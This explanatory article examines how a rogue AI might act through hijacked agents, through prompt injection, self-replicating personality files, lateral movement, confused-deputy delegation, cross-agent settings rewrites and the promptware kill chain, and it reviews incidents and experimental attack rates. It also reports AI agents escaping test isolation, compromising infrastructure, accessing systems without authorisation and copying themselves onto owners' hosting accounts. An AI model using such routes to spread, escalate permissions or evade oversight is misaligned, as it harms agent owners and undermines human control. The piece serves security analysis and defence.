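# Lateral movement and permission chaining across compromised AI agents

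## What does it mean for a rogue AI to run on other people's agents?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. Even without a copy of itself to run, it might act through other people's AI agents, using the keys, accounts and spending limits that the owners gave those agents. This differs from the familiar picture, in which a rogue AI escapes by copying itself off its developer's computers. Computer security already has terms for how intruders do this with office computers and staff logins, by stealing credentials, raising their permissions and moving from one machine to the next. Whether those terms fit agents, and how much an intruder gains by controlling several agents at once, are fairly new questions.

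### Agents, and how outsiders take them over

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The model's weights, a very large file of numbers, store what it learned in training. A model can only produce text on its own. Surrounding software (a "scaffold" or "framework") makes it an agent by running it in a loop. The software gives the model the task and the situation so far, the model writes the next action, and the software carries out that action and gives the model the result. The actions available to an agent, such as searching the web, sending an email, running a program or paying a bill, are called its tools. Most agents also keep a memory, often plain text files that the software loads at the start of each session, so a note saved in one session can affect what the agent does in later ones.

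A grant is a permission that lets an agent call a tool, read data, use an account or spend money. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm has an agent that handles supplier mail, with grants to read the inbox, look up orders and schedule payments up to a limit. When the agent schedules a payment, the payment system checks that the request comes from the agent, but not what led the agent to make it.

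That gap matters because the agent reads mail from strangers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to answer the night's email. One message contains text that an attacker wrote for the agent, and the agent looks up the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker. Planting instructions in what an agent reads is called prompt injection. It is the usual way to hijack an agent, which means making it pursue someone else's goal.

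The flaw is hard to remove. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, says the usual defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the centre's warning that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command, does have one. The NCSC prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security term for a program that an outsider leads into misusing its own authority.

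Training lowers the odds that a prompt injection will hijack an agent. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, who retrained a small model on thousands of injections that had worked against it. They did this twice, using attacks from a different tool each time. Unfamiliar attacks then hijacked one retrained version on as many as 19 of 40 tasks and the other on as many as 11. The researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already succeeded on them, so the rates don't show how often attacks would succeed in everyday use. The researchers' own training method worked much better, stopping nearly all off-the-shelf attacks on a public test bed. Even so, attackers who rewrote their text for around 250 tries succeeded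 on up to a tenth of the 40 hard tasks. All of these models were small, and stronger ones may well resist better. But repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances, and an attacker with many agents to try doesn't need to hijack any particular one.

In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique widely. A year later there were clearer signs of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a survey by the security vendor Ox Security of 542,207 open source components between July and October 2026. Some of these were MCP servers, programs that supply agents with tools through a common protocol. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injections or poisoned tool descriptions, while 16% ran code on installation or loading. Among flagged agent skills (add-on instructions for agents), the figures were 26% and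 zero. Ox's research lead explained the shift by saying, "The agent already has the permissions it needs." These percentages cover only components that a security vendor had already flagged, and they don't show how many agents were affected.

### Three ways for a rogue AI to run

Any AI needs a model running on a computer somewhere, and a rogue one could come by that in three ways.

A rogue AI could copy its weights to hardware it controls and run them there, where no provider could cut it off. But the weights are a very large file, the developer guards them, and running them takes a lot of specialised hardware.

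A rogue AI could use a commercial model service without copying the model's weights, paying with its own money or using a stolen API key. The AI would then consist of text files and software that sends requests to a model on the provider's computers. The provider could close the account, and every request would cost someone money.

A rogue AI could instead run inside agents that other people own. The owner supplies the machine, pays for the model and has already granted the agent its permissions, so the rogue AI supplies only text. Such an agent is a host, and the rogue AI acts through it with borrowed authority, which ends when the owner cleans the host or switches it off.

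A rogue AI could run on other people's agents in at least two ways. It might do its thinking elsewhere, perhaps still on its developer's servers, and control the agents by sending them messages, as a criminal controls a botnet (a network of infected computers). Or it might exist only as goals and instructions in the agents' memory files, in which case each agent's own model would do all the thinking and the rogue AI would be only as capable as that model. Shutting down the original AI would stop the first arrangement but not the second.

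### Personality self-replicators

*Personality Self-Replicators* (eggsyntax, March 2026) examines the model-service version in detail. It was prompted by OpenClaw, an open source agent framework that drew intense interest from late January 2026. A small set of text files, about 50 KB in all, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. Because the framework is free to download and the provider hosts the model, an agent needs only to copy its files to another server and start the framework there to reproduce.

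In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account with a hosting company to create a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its personality files over and starts the new instance. Such copying is worrying when Alice has stopped paying attention or has no control over the machine where the copy runs.

The text files are far smaller than a set of weights, which is why eggsyntax expects this to happen sooner than weight theft. The files and the agent's history would take up 1 MB at a generous estimate, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up roughly 1 TB, a million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text would upload in about a second and the weights in a little over nine days. A data centre has far faster connections, but it also has people watching for transfers as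 large as a terabyte.

Such agents could be easy or very hard to shut down. A hosting company can close the server, a model provider can refuse the requests, and payment firms can cut off the money. But the agent can switch to another provider, or eventually to an open model that nobody can withdraw. Moltbunker, a project that claimed to offer agents hosting with no central operator, partly prompted the post. In eggsyntax's view, it was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent within a year seemed plausible.

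As for harm, eggsyntax puts personality self-replicators nearer to computer viruses than to escaped weights. The post argues that a model able to steal and run its own weights must be so advanced that a takeover is a real risk, whereas copying a few text files takes very little skill. The expected damage comes from spreading and persisting: scams, phishing, spam, and computing power used at someone else's expense. Such damage can still be serious. Police from eight countries moved against the Emotet malware in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year. Selection also matters, since agents can alter their own files and the versions that spread best are the ones that remain. eggsyntax describes this thinking as preliminary and knew of no good analysis of how capable or reliable OpenClaw agents were over long tasks.

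RepliBench, a set of tests of replication skills that the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, already included the same threat under the label "API only" (an API is the interface through which software calls a model service). In a note added on 25 March, eggsyntax acknowledged this and wrote that any credit for conceiving of the problem belongs to the RepliBench team.

A personality self-replicator copies itself to a new server, while a hijacker takes over a host that is already running. This difference affects how well the comparison with viruses holds. A copy on a new server has only the keys and money it brought along, while a hijacked bookkeeping agent comes with access to an inbox, an order database and a payment limit. The harm from a hijack depends mostly on what owners have allowed their agents to do, which eggsyntax's estimate is not meant to measure. A self-replicator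 may also start out using someone else's permissions, as BobClaw's copy did when it was created on Alice's hosting account.

Text can also spread through hosts without a new server. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes an injection that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026. OpenAI's automated attack-finding system produced the injection, which made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the injection into its own outgoing email or files, where another agent might read it. OpenAI saw this only in simulated tool calls, and its published examples show a single agent reproducing the text, with no chain of agents passing it on.

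### What an office break-in looks like

The terms for moving between hosts come from ordinary network intrusion. Two standard references for them are the definitions from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of intruders' techniques.

Suppose an intruder gains control of a sales clerk's laptop by sending the clerk a fake invoice. The clerk has access to little beyond the customer list. The intruder finds a saved password for the company's shared drive on the laptop and copies it. This is credential theft, and it is attractive because, as CISA notes, an intruder with a legitimate login is harder to detect. Next, the intruder emails someone in the accounts department from the clerk's real mailbox. The colleague trusts the sender and opens the attachment, which gives the intruder control of a second computer. Moving from one compromised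 machine, account or agent to another is called lateral movement, and MITRE lists this use of a trusted colleague's mailbox as one of its techniques, internal spearphishing. So far the intruder has had only the rights of ordinary staff, but a badly configured program on the second computer lets the intruder act as the computer's administrator. Gaining permissions beyond those first held is called privilege escalation.

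Lateral movement and privilege escalation often occur together, but either can happen without the other. An intruder can move through twenty laptops without gaining higher rights, or become administrator of the first one without moving to another.

The same thing can happen with agents in place of the clerk and the accountant. A hijacked sales agent sends the accounts agent a message, and the accounts agent trusts it because it comes from inside the firm. There is good reason to expect intruders to try this. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, points out that outsiders can reach only a small fraction of an organisation's agents, and that the agents further in may have more access and responsibility. In May, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance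 on agents, and CISA's announcement listed privilege escalation among the new risks. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), advises organisations to consider whether something less risky than an agent could do a repetitive job.

The analogy is inexact in one way, because an agent's model may refuse any new request, while a computer under an intruder's control runs whatever code the intruder gives it.

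### Does holding more hosts raise the cap?

A rogue AI running on a single host has only that host's permissions. Through the bookkeeper's agent, it can read one inbox, query one database and schedule payments up to a fixed limit. How much more, if anything, could it do with many hosts?

The access a rogue AI gains by running on other people's agents depends on which agents it controls. Ten agents with identical permissions over the same accounts can work faster than one, but they reach nothing new. If the agents have different permissions, or the same permissions for different owners, the rogue AI can do whatever each agent may do. It can also combine permissions to do things that no single agent could. Suppose one agent may add suppliers to a firm's approved list but cannot pay anyone, while another may pay any approved supplier but cannot change the list. Neither agent alone can send money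 to a stranger, but a rogue AI that controls both can have the first approve the stranger and the second pay.

Permission chaining means using the result of one grant to make another usable. The combined reach of a set of grants G, written R(G), is everything the grants allow once someone has followed every such chain. If two hosts have grants G₁ and G₂, their combined reach R(G₁ ∪ G₂) always includes R(G₁) and R(G₂). The amount it includes beyond these two matters because an owner who checks each agent separately will not see it. More hosts also bring more owners who might notice something wrong, so the practical gain could be smaller than the combined reach suggests.

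### Where the evidence comes from

No case of a rogue AI running on hijacked agents had been confirmed by late November 2026, though one may have gone unnoticed. As eggsyntax observes, an agent that does no visible harm is hard to detect because from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* recounts how the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on an acquaintance's guess that a superintelligence might be behind a run of outages that November, but investigators and the companies traced three of them to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. The same article quotes a September forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet, though nobody has observed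 such a botnet.

The evidence has to come from related cases. Human attackers hijack agents, which shows that it can be done but reveals little about what an AI would do with the access. Experimenters can observe control passing from one agent to another, but in settings they built themselves. Laboratories have also had trouble with their own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the company's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity tests, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models accessed real systems without authorisation, though all three blamed misconfigured test environments.

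OpenAI's July agents come closest to this scenario, but they were the company's own, and they got into Hugging Face through exposed credentials and software flaws rather than by hijacking anyone's agent. They also could not have supported themselves. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* compares them with a definition from researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, under which a self-sovereign agent earns revenue, holds its own funds, buys its own computing power and replicates to persist. The July agents did none of these things, and somebody else was paying for every machine they used.

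## How does a hijacked agent get another agent to act for it?

A hijacked agent can use another agent's permissions by asking it to act, without breaking into it. When a hijacked sales agent asks an accounts agent to pay a bill, the accounts agent uses its own permission to make a payment for someone who isn't authorized to make it. This requires no stolen password or software malfunction.

That makes the accounts agent a confused deputy, a term the NCSC adapted for language models. The original case is decades older and still shows well how the error happens.

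### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. They could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to.

The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Hardy's team wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

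The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned what the billing file was called and entered that name as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the billing file, the operating system allowed it because of the licence for SYSX. The compiler wrote over the billing records, and the company lost them.

Hardy traces the error to the compiler's two sources of authority. It got some from the customer who ran it and more from the licence. The compiler was supposed to use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use.

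The obvious restrictions on where the compiler can write don't solve the problem. Limiting output to the customer's own directory would block customers who had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Blocking every file in SYSX would stop people who had legitimate access to files there, and SYSX did not exist when programmers wrote that part of the compiler. Blocking only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared.

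No one had written faulty code, either. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct until the team granted the licence, which made it unsafe even though the code hadn't changed. Similarly, an agent that reads email and drafts replies may be fairly harmless until its owner adds a payment tool. After that, every email it reads could lead to a payment.

Tymshare changed its operating system so that a program could choose between its two authorities, which would have stopped this customer. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files needed protection too.

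### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which comes from a program's identity and applies to everything the program does, no matter who prompted the request. Most computers still work this way. A program on a laptop usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, and it uses those rights when it requests a file by name.

Agents typically have ambient authority as well, which is why the bookkeeper's payment system would accept a payment that a supplier's email had prompted.

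Hardy proposed solving this with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a thing and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so they could not make the compiler write to it. The operating system would no longer need to work out whose authority applied, because each request would include the capability that authorized it.

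Hardy had a stake in this conclusion, as he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS relied on capabilities throughout. But his argument still holds, because if permission comes with the reference, a person without permission has no reference to pass on.

It is less clear how far this helps with agents. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability discipline. That seems right for Hardy's compiler, whose fixed code would always use one capability for statistics and the other for debugging. But a language model chooses what to do based on the text it reads, so if the bookkeeper has given the agent a capability to make payments, a stranger's email might still lead the model to use it. A capability to pay one supplier a fixed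 sum leaves little room for misuse, but one that covers a whole email service still grants too much, as Surapani and colleagues acknowledge. They also found no agent framework that applied the discipline from end to end.

### A formal condition

A more exact definition appears in Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. They represent permissions as pairs. Write P for the set of all pairs (x, y) such that x has permission to access y. Suppose an authenticated user u, meaning one whose identity the system has checked, asks an agent a for something that involves a resource r. The agent is a confused deputy if it accesses r for the user even though

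(u, r) ∉ P and (a, r) ∈ P.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own permission when it should have used the employee's.

The condition also applies between agents, with the hijacked agent in the user's place. The sales agent has no permission to make payments, but the accounts agent does and pays because the sales agent asked. The hijacker gains no new access this way if the sales agent could already make payments or if the accounts agent could not make them either.

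A stranger who hides instructions in an invoice is not an authenticated user, so the condition doesn't cover what the stranger does. Siu and colleagues treat that as indirect prompt injection. Under their definition, the instruction must come from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's task. The second requirement matters because people often want agents to follow outside text. For example, a cooking agent should take the oven temperature from a recipe website, even though nobody has authenticated the website.

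An attack that passes through two agents can involve both errors. The stranger's text hijacks the sales agent by prompt injection. The sales agent, which the firm's systems recognise, then uses the accounts agent as a deputy, and the accounts agent receives only a request from a recognised agent.

To catch this, the accounts agent's software would have to identify which piece of text led to the request and where that text originally came from. Siu and colleagues define ideal functions that would supply this information, but offer them as a standard for judging defences because perfect versions may not exist in practice. It is hard to work out what influenced even one model, and with several agents, each agent must also pass on the record of where an instruction came from whenever it hands work to another.

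### How a read-only task becomes a payment

Surapani and colleagues give a worked example of that record getting lost. A user asks an agent only to read the invoices in an inbox and summarise them. The agent is an orchestrator, which plans a job and gives parts of it to other agents, called sub-agents.

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarise their emails, and one email contains text planted by a stranger that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The sub-agent then makes the payment by calling a payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service correctly identifies the caller, but it cannot tell that an email prompted the call or that the user authorised only a summary.

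The limit was easy to lose because it existed only in the wording of the user's request. OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on a person's behalf, expresses permissions as broad scopes such as reading files or sending email. A scope doesn't record why the user granted it, which recipients the user had in mind or when the job is over. An orchestrator also shortens and rephrases a task when it delegates part of it, and can drop a condition such as "only read". Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem, in which the final action has a valid identity behind it but is no longer connected to what the user authorised.

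They don't regard delegation itself as unsafe. An orchestrator could give a sub-agent read-only permission, and the payment would then fail whatever the email contained. In the example, the finance sub-agent's credential allows payments, and nothing restricts it to what this job needs.

Two models also have to make mistakes before any money moves. The orchestrator must act on the planted text, and the finance sub-agent must accept a payment request that came from a summarising job. The example is an illustration, so it doesn't show how often either would happen.

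Hardy's compiler went wrong in a broadly similar way, but Surapani and colleagues note three differences. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas an agent's decision depends on the wording of what it has read and can vary between runs, so an attack that fails once might work later. The compiler's authority came from two parties on one machine, while an agent's may come through a user, the company that operates the agent, the software it runs on, sub-agents and outside services, so there may be no single party with enough information to spot the error. The compiler also received the troublesome file name as an explicit instruction, whereas an agent finds the attacker's request inside an email, a document or the output of a tool, surrounded by mostly harmless text.

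### Messages and delegation

A hijacked agent can influence another by sending it a direct message, by writing to stored text that both read, or by changing the other agent's settings. Sending a direct message is the simplest route, and in 2026 researchers found a case of this in Google's software development.

Google keeps the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, in a public GitHub repository. Anyone can open an issue there to report a bug or make a request. A low-privilege agent read each new issue and posted an analysis from a bot account. A second agent, which had permission to change code, started work when an owner, member or collaborator posted a command in a comment, and the bot account counted as a collaborator.

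The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Pillar Security exploited this arrangement in a demonstration. They wrote an issue that led the first agent to post the command, and the second agent's workflow accepted it. The software checked who posted the comment but could not check who was behind it. The researchers then ran their own code on the machine that did the second agent's work and copied the bot's access token.

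Someone reviewing the second agent's permissions might have missed how much it could do. Its configuration file listed permissions for one token, but the job used another, whose exact permissions were not public. It is also unclear how far an attacker could have gone. Public records don't show whether the token allowed direct changes to the main code, and Google told Pillar that the cloud account involved belonged to a separate project.

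Google deleted the three workflows in a change dated 9 June, explaining that they had processed untrusted content with broad credentials. The flaw was in the repository's automation, so it did not reach developers who had installed the toolkit, and The Hacker News reports no evidence of attackers using it. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Експерти б'ють на сполох*, which cites The Register, Google declined to pay a bounty on the grounds that an attacker would still need social engineering and a human maintainer's approval. Pillar's report describes a related attack in which a maintainer had to accept the altered code, but The Hacker News mentions no such approval before the researchers ran their code and copied the token.

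Lisichkin (2026), one of Pillar's researchers, calls this the first case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Pillar is a security vendor and has an interest in making such claims. The claim can be true only of production systems, because researchers had already demonstrated agents attacking each other. The case is still useful evidence because Google had set up both agents for its own work, with ordinary permissions, and the researchers needed only a public form to reach the first.

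Attackers can also use messages to trigger an agent's tools without persuading its model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes flaws in which the confused deputy was the software that runs the agent. The software accepted data that looked like a tool call without checking that the model had produced it. In several of these attacks the model never ran, so training it to refuse would not have stopped them.

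The attackers still needed some access. They had to be logged-in users at Amazon Web Services, and with Vercel's packages they already had to be running code inside the agent's sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain it. A hijacked agent with its own login could have met Amazon's condition. All three companies have issued fixes. On 5 August, a similar shortcut remained in Strands, an open source framework from Amazon, but an attacker could use it only in applications that let outsiders supply or alter the structured conversation. The Hacker News points out that an attacker gains nothing from an agent that has no sensitive tools.

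### Shared memory and documents

A hijacked agent can influence another agent without messaging it, by saving instructions in a customer record, a project file or a shared memory. Any agent that later reads the instructions may follow them. The hijacked agent doesn't have to identify those agents in advance, and days may pass before one of them reads the text.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) discusses several demonstrations of one hijacked agent getting another to act for it. In March 2024, researchers built Morris II, a worm that spread between AI email assistants. A malicious message stayed in the victim's mail archive until the assistant retrieved it while dealing with other mail. The assistant then copied the message's instructions into its outgoing mail, which put them in other people's archives. In December 2025, AgentHopper spread in a similar way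 between coding assistants, through the repositories where programmers store and share code.

How reliably such text takes effect depends on where it is stored. A message in an archive does nothing until the agent searches for something related, which may never happen, whereas text in the agent's memory files influences all of its later work. Lateral movement also depends on who else reads the same store. A poisoned private memory repeatedly affects one agent, while a poisoned team document can reach every agent that works for the team.

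Stored text also makes the original source harder to trace. When an agent reads a stranger's email, it can at least tell from the sender's address that the text came from outside. If a hijacked agent rewrites the same request as a note in the firm's project file, the note's author is one of the firm's own agents. A second agent that checks only who wrote the note will find nothing wrong. The same problem arises when agents work in a chain, each taking the previous one's output as input, because an instruction can enter at the start and cause harm several steps later.

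### Write access to another agent's settings

Messages and documents can only lead an agent to use permissions it already has. Changing its settings can give it new ones.

*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger published on Embrace The Red in September 2025, describes how a hijacked coding agent could get another to act for it on a programmer's computer. Many programmers use two or more coding agents on the same project, for instance to have one review the other's work. Each agent loads its settings and standing instructions from files. Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could lead one agent to alter another agent's files. The next time the programmer started the second agent, it loaded the changes and could do things it couldn't do before, such as run commands without asking. The second agent could then do the same for the first.

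This is privilege escalation. The model's ability to refuse requests doesn't protect against it, because the software applies the new settings before the model can refuse.

Rehberger had earlier shown that several coding agents could rewrite their own settings, and vendors responded by requiring the user's permission for such changes. Willison (2025), in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, a comment on Rehberger's post, points out that this protection fails when several agents share a machine. Each vendor only stopped its own agent from changing its own settings without permission, so that agent may still be able to write to another's.

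Rehberger reported his demonstration to Microsoft, whose coding assistant was used in it. Microsoft did not consider the problem severe enough to need an immediate fix, though Embrace The Red adds that the team might improve its protections later. The response is easier to understand when each product is considered separately, since coding agents are meant to write files and loading settings from a file is normal. The weakness appears only when someone runs both agents in the same place.

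The risk extends beyond programmers' laptops. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that a single edit permission on Google's AI platform was enough to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project.

### A deputy at Meta's help desk

A confused deputy can do a lot of damage without a second agent. In December 2025 Meta announced an AI support assistant for people who had lost access to their Facebook or Instagram accounts. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), attackers apparently asked the assistant to change the email address on someone else's Instagram account and then requested a password reset. Researchers found that this worked even on accounts with two-factor authentication, which normally requires a second proof of identity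 at login.

On 1 June 2026, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue and was securing the affected accounts. Meta later confirmed that attackers had potentially compromised 20,225 accounts, according to Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026). The same article reports that proper email verification was missing for six weeks, although Engadget cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Some users claimed the takeovers continued after Stone's statement. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeats, without confirmation from Meta, a Telegram channel's claim that the company had only removed a button.

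The assistant needed considerable authority because people who are locked out of their accounts cannot change their own details. The attackers had no right to alter the accounts, but the assistant did, and it made the changes for them. This is close to the formal condition, but Siu and colleagues assume that the system has correctly identified the user and that the user lacks permission. Meta's system seems to have treated the attackers as the accounts' owners, so it also failed to establish identity.

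It is unclear from published reports whether the attackers manipulated the model or the tools behind it lacked a check. Lacsina's *Hackers tricked Meta AI into hijacking Instagram accounts* describes a support system that was "seemingly persuaded to trust the wrong user". If the only problem was a missing check, an ordinary web form with the same tools would have been just as easy to abuse.

This case is relevant to rogue AI because the assistant was open to the public. A hijacked agent that could browse the web might have made the same requests, even if its owner had no connection with Meta. To move laterally inside a firm, a hijacked agent has to find another agent with useful permissions, but a public assistant accepts requests from anyone and may have authority over millions of accounts.

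### The promptware kill chain

Getting a second agent to act is usually one step in a longer attack. Brodt and colleagues divide such attacks into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security analysts use for conventional intrusions. They call the malicious text promptware, because it behaves like malware but runs on a language model.

The attacker gets text into what the model reads (initial access), then gets past the model's refusals (here called privilege escalation). The text may next make the agent look for useful data and tools (reconnaissance), survive into later sessions (persistence), and make the agent fetch new orders from the attacker (command and control). It may also spread to other agents, users or programs (lateral movement). The last stage is the harm, such as stealing data or moving money (actions on objective). Attackers can skip or combine stages.

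They use "privilege escalation" in an unusual way, applying it to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its training or instructions tell it to refuse. Jailbreaking adds no access rights, so an agent without a payment tool still cannot send money after it is jailbroken. 33 of their 36 cases include this stage, but that doesn't show that attackers gained new permissions in any of them.

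The 36 cases are prominent incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Lateral movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 11 |

The paper is inconsistent about how many attacks reached four or more stages. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, but the table of stages and a count of the individual cases both come to 22. The 15 matches the count for the last period alone. The 21 probably comes from a sentence in the text that lists two five-stage attacks for 2024, where the table lists three.

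Brodt and colleagues count lateral movement in 11 of their 36 cases, and it became more common over time. But they define it broadly. Four of the 11 involve an agent abusing its permissions, for instance to operate other programs on the same device, and another involves a coding assistant inserting a backdoor into software. At most six involve malicious text passing from one agent or AI application to another. The upward trend is also hard to interpret, because they chose well-known cases and researchers may have demonstrated more elaborate attacks only because simple ones were no longer new.

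Command and control, which a rogue AI running elsewhere would need to send its hosts new orders, was much rarer. Only two of the 36 cases achieved it through the language model itself. In October 2024, researchers planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a web page for further commands. In January 2026, another attack made Microsoft's Copilot keep fetching new instructions from a server during a session. Several other attackers used an agent to run code on a machine, then installed conventional remote-control malware and no longer needed the agent.

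## How often do agents obey a compromised agent in experiments?

The attacks on Google's repository and on email assistants show that one agent can get another to act for a stranger, but not how often this works, because a demonstration only has to succeed once. In repeated trials, agents in some set-ups carried out a harmful request that came through another agent more than nine times in ten, and in others almost never. The rates depend on the model, the wording, the tools and what the researchers counted as success.

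### What counts as success

If a hijacked sales agent asks the accounts agent to pay a stranger, the accounts agent may reply that it will pay. It may then call the payment tool with the stranger's details, and the money may leave the firm's account.

Often, one of these outcomes occurs without the others. An agent can promise a payment but never call the payment tool, or it can call the tool and have the bank reject the payment. A tool can also run without anyone persuading a model, as happened with the flaws at Amazon and Vercel. Papers tend to report a single "attack success rate", which could refer to any of these outcomes.

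Attacks through memory also involve a delay. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated system for attacking OpenClaw-style agents in tests, checks separately whether outside content gets into an agent's stored files and whether corrupted files cause harm during a later task. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, cites 98.2% "injection success" for one attack on agents' memories, but that is how often text got into memory, and agents may have acted on it less often.

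### A false report inside a team of agents

An orchestrator often chooses which agent acts next based on what the other agents report. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested whether an outsider could exploit those reports in three open source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The tests used four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

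In each trial, a user asked the system to look at a file or web page containing text that imitated an error message and gave a false reason for running some code. The agent that opened the file or page passed this on as a report about its own work, and the system then turned to an agent that could run code. The first agent wasn't pursuing the attacker's goal in any lasting way, so the experiment measures how far a false claim spreads among the agents, not how persuasive a hijacked agent could be.

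Triedman and his co-authors ran each variant ten times. Their main web test combined two wordings of the user's request with three fake errors, which makes about 60 runs for each pairing of a model with an orchestrator. The code would give an attacker remote control of the computer. They altered the code-running agent to leave a marker and stop when it was about to run this code, and they counted that as a success. In most successful runs the code never started, so this measure belongs to the second kind of outcome, a tool call.

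The attack success rate ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o mini in an AutoGen team whose members took turns in a fixed order. Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% across the five orchestrators, but their figures for individual models average 49% to 77%. They seem to have switched AutoGen's web-page and local-file averages.

GPT-4o's behaviour differed the most between direct requests and the web attack. When the user openly asked for the harmful program, it refused 72% of the time and never ran one. In the web attack, it ran one in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the web page disguised the program as a step towards reading something, while the user's request made its purpose plain. Gemini 1.5 Flash was more likely to run the program when asked directly (41% of requests) than in the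 web attacks (only about a third).

One agent's refusal did not always stop the team. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a note warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it anyway. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. The warnings were lost between agents, much as the read-only condition was in the invoice example.

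### Users, documents and peers compared

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compare senders more closely in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tested 18 models, in versions dated from November 2024 to July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each time, they tried to make an agent install malware using a terminal, a tool for typing commands to the computer.

The malicious text reached the agent when a user typed it, when the agent found it hidden in a document, or when a second agent passed on the command. In the peer test, the agent that read the poisoned document had no terminal, so it had to ask another agent that had one. Lupinacci and his co-authors counted a success only when the malware ran and connected to the attacker's machine. This is the third kind of outcome, an effect in the world, although it occurred on a test computer.

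The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious text, tried each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. They found 94.4% of models vulnerable when the text came from a user, 83.3% when it came from a document, and 100% when it came from a peer agent. The 100% figure means that every model failed at least once in up to 18 attempts, not that agents obeyed their peers every time. Counting how many of the six versions worked on each model gives a better idea of how likely it is to obey.

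| | User | Document | Peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that failed at least once | 17 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Versions that worked, all models | 80 of 108 | 63 of 108 | 88 of 108 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
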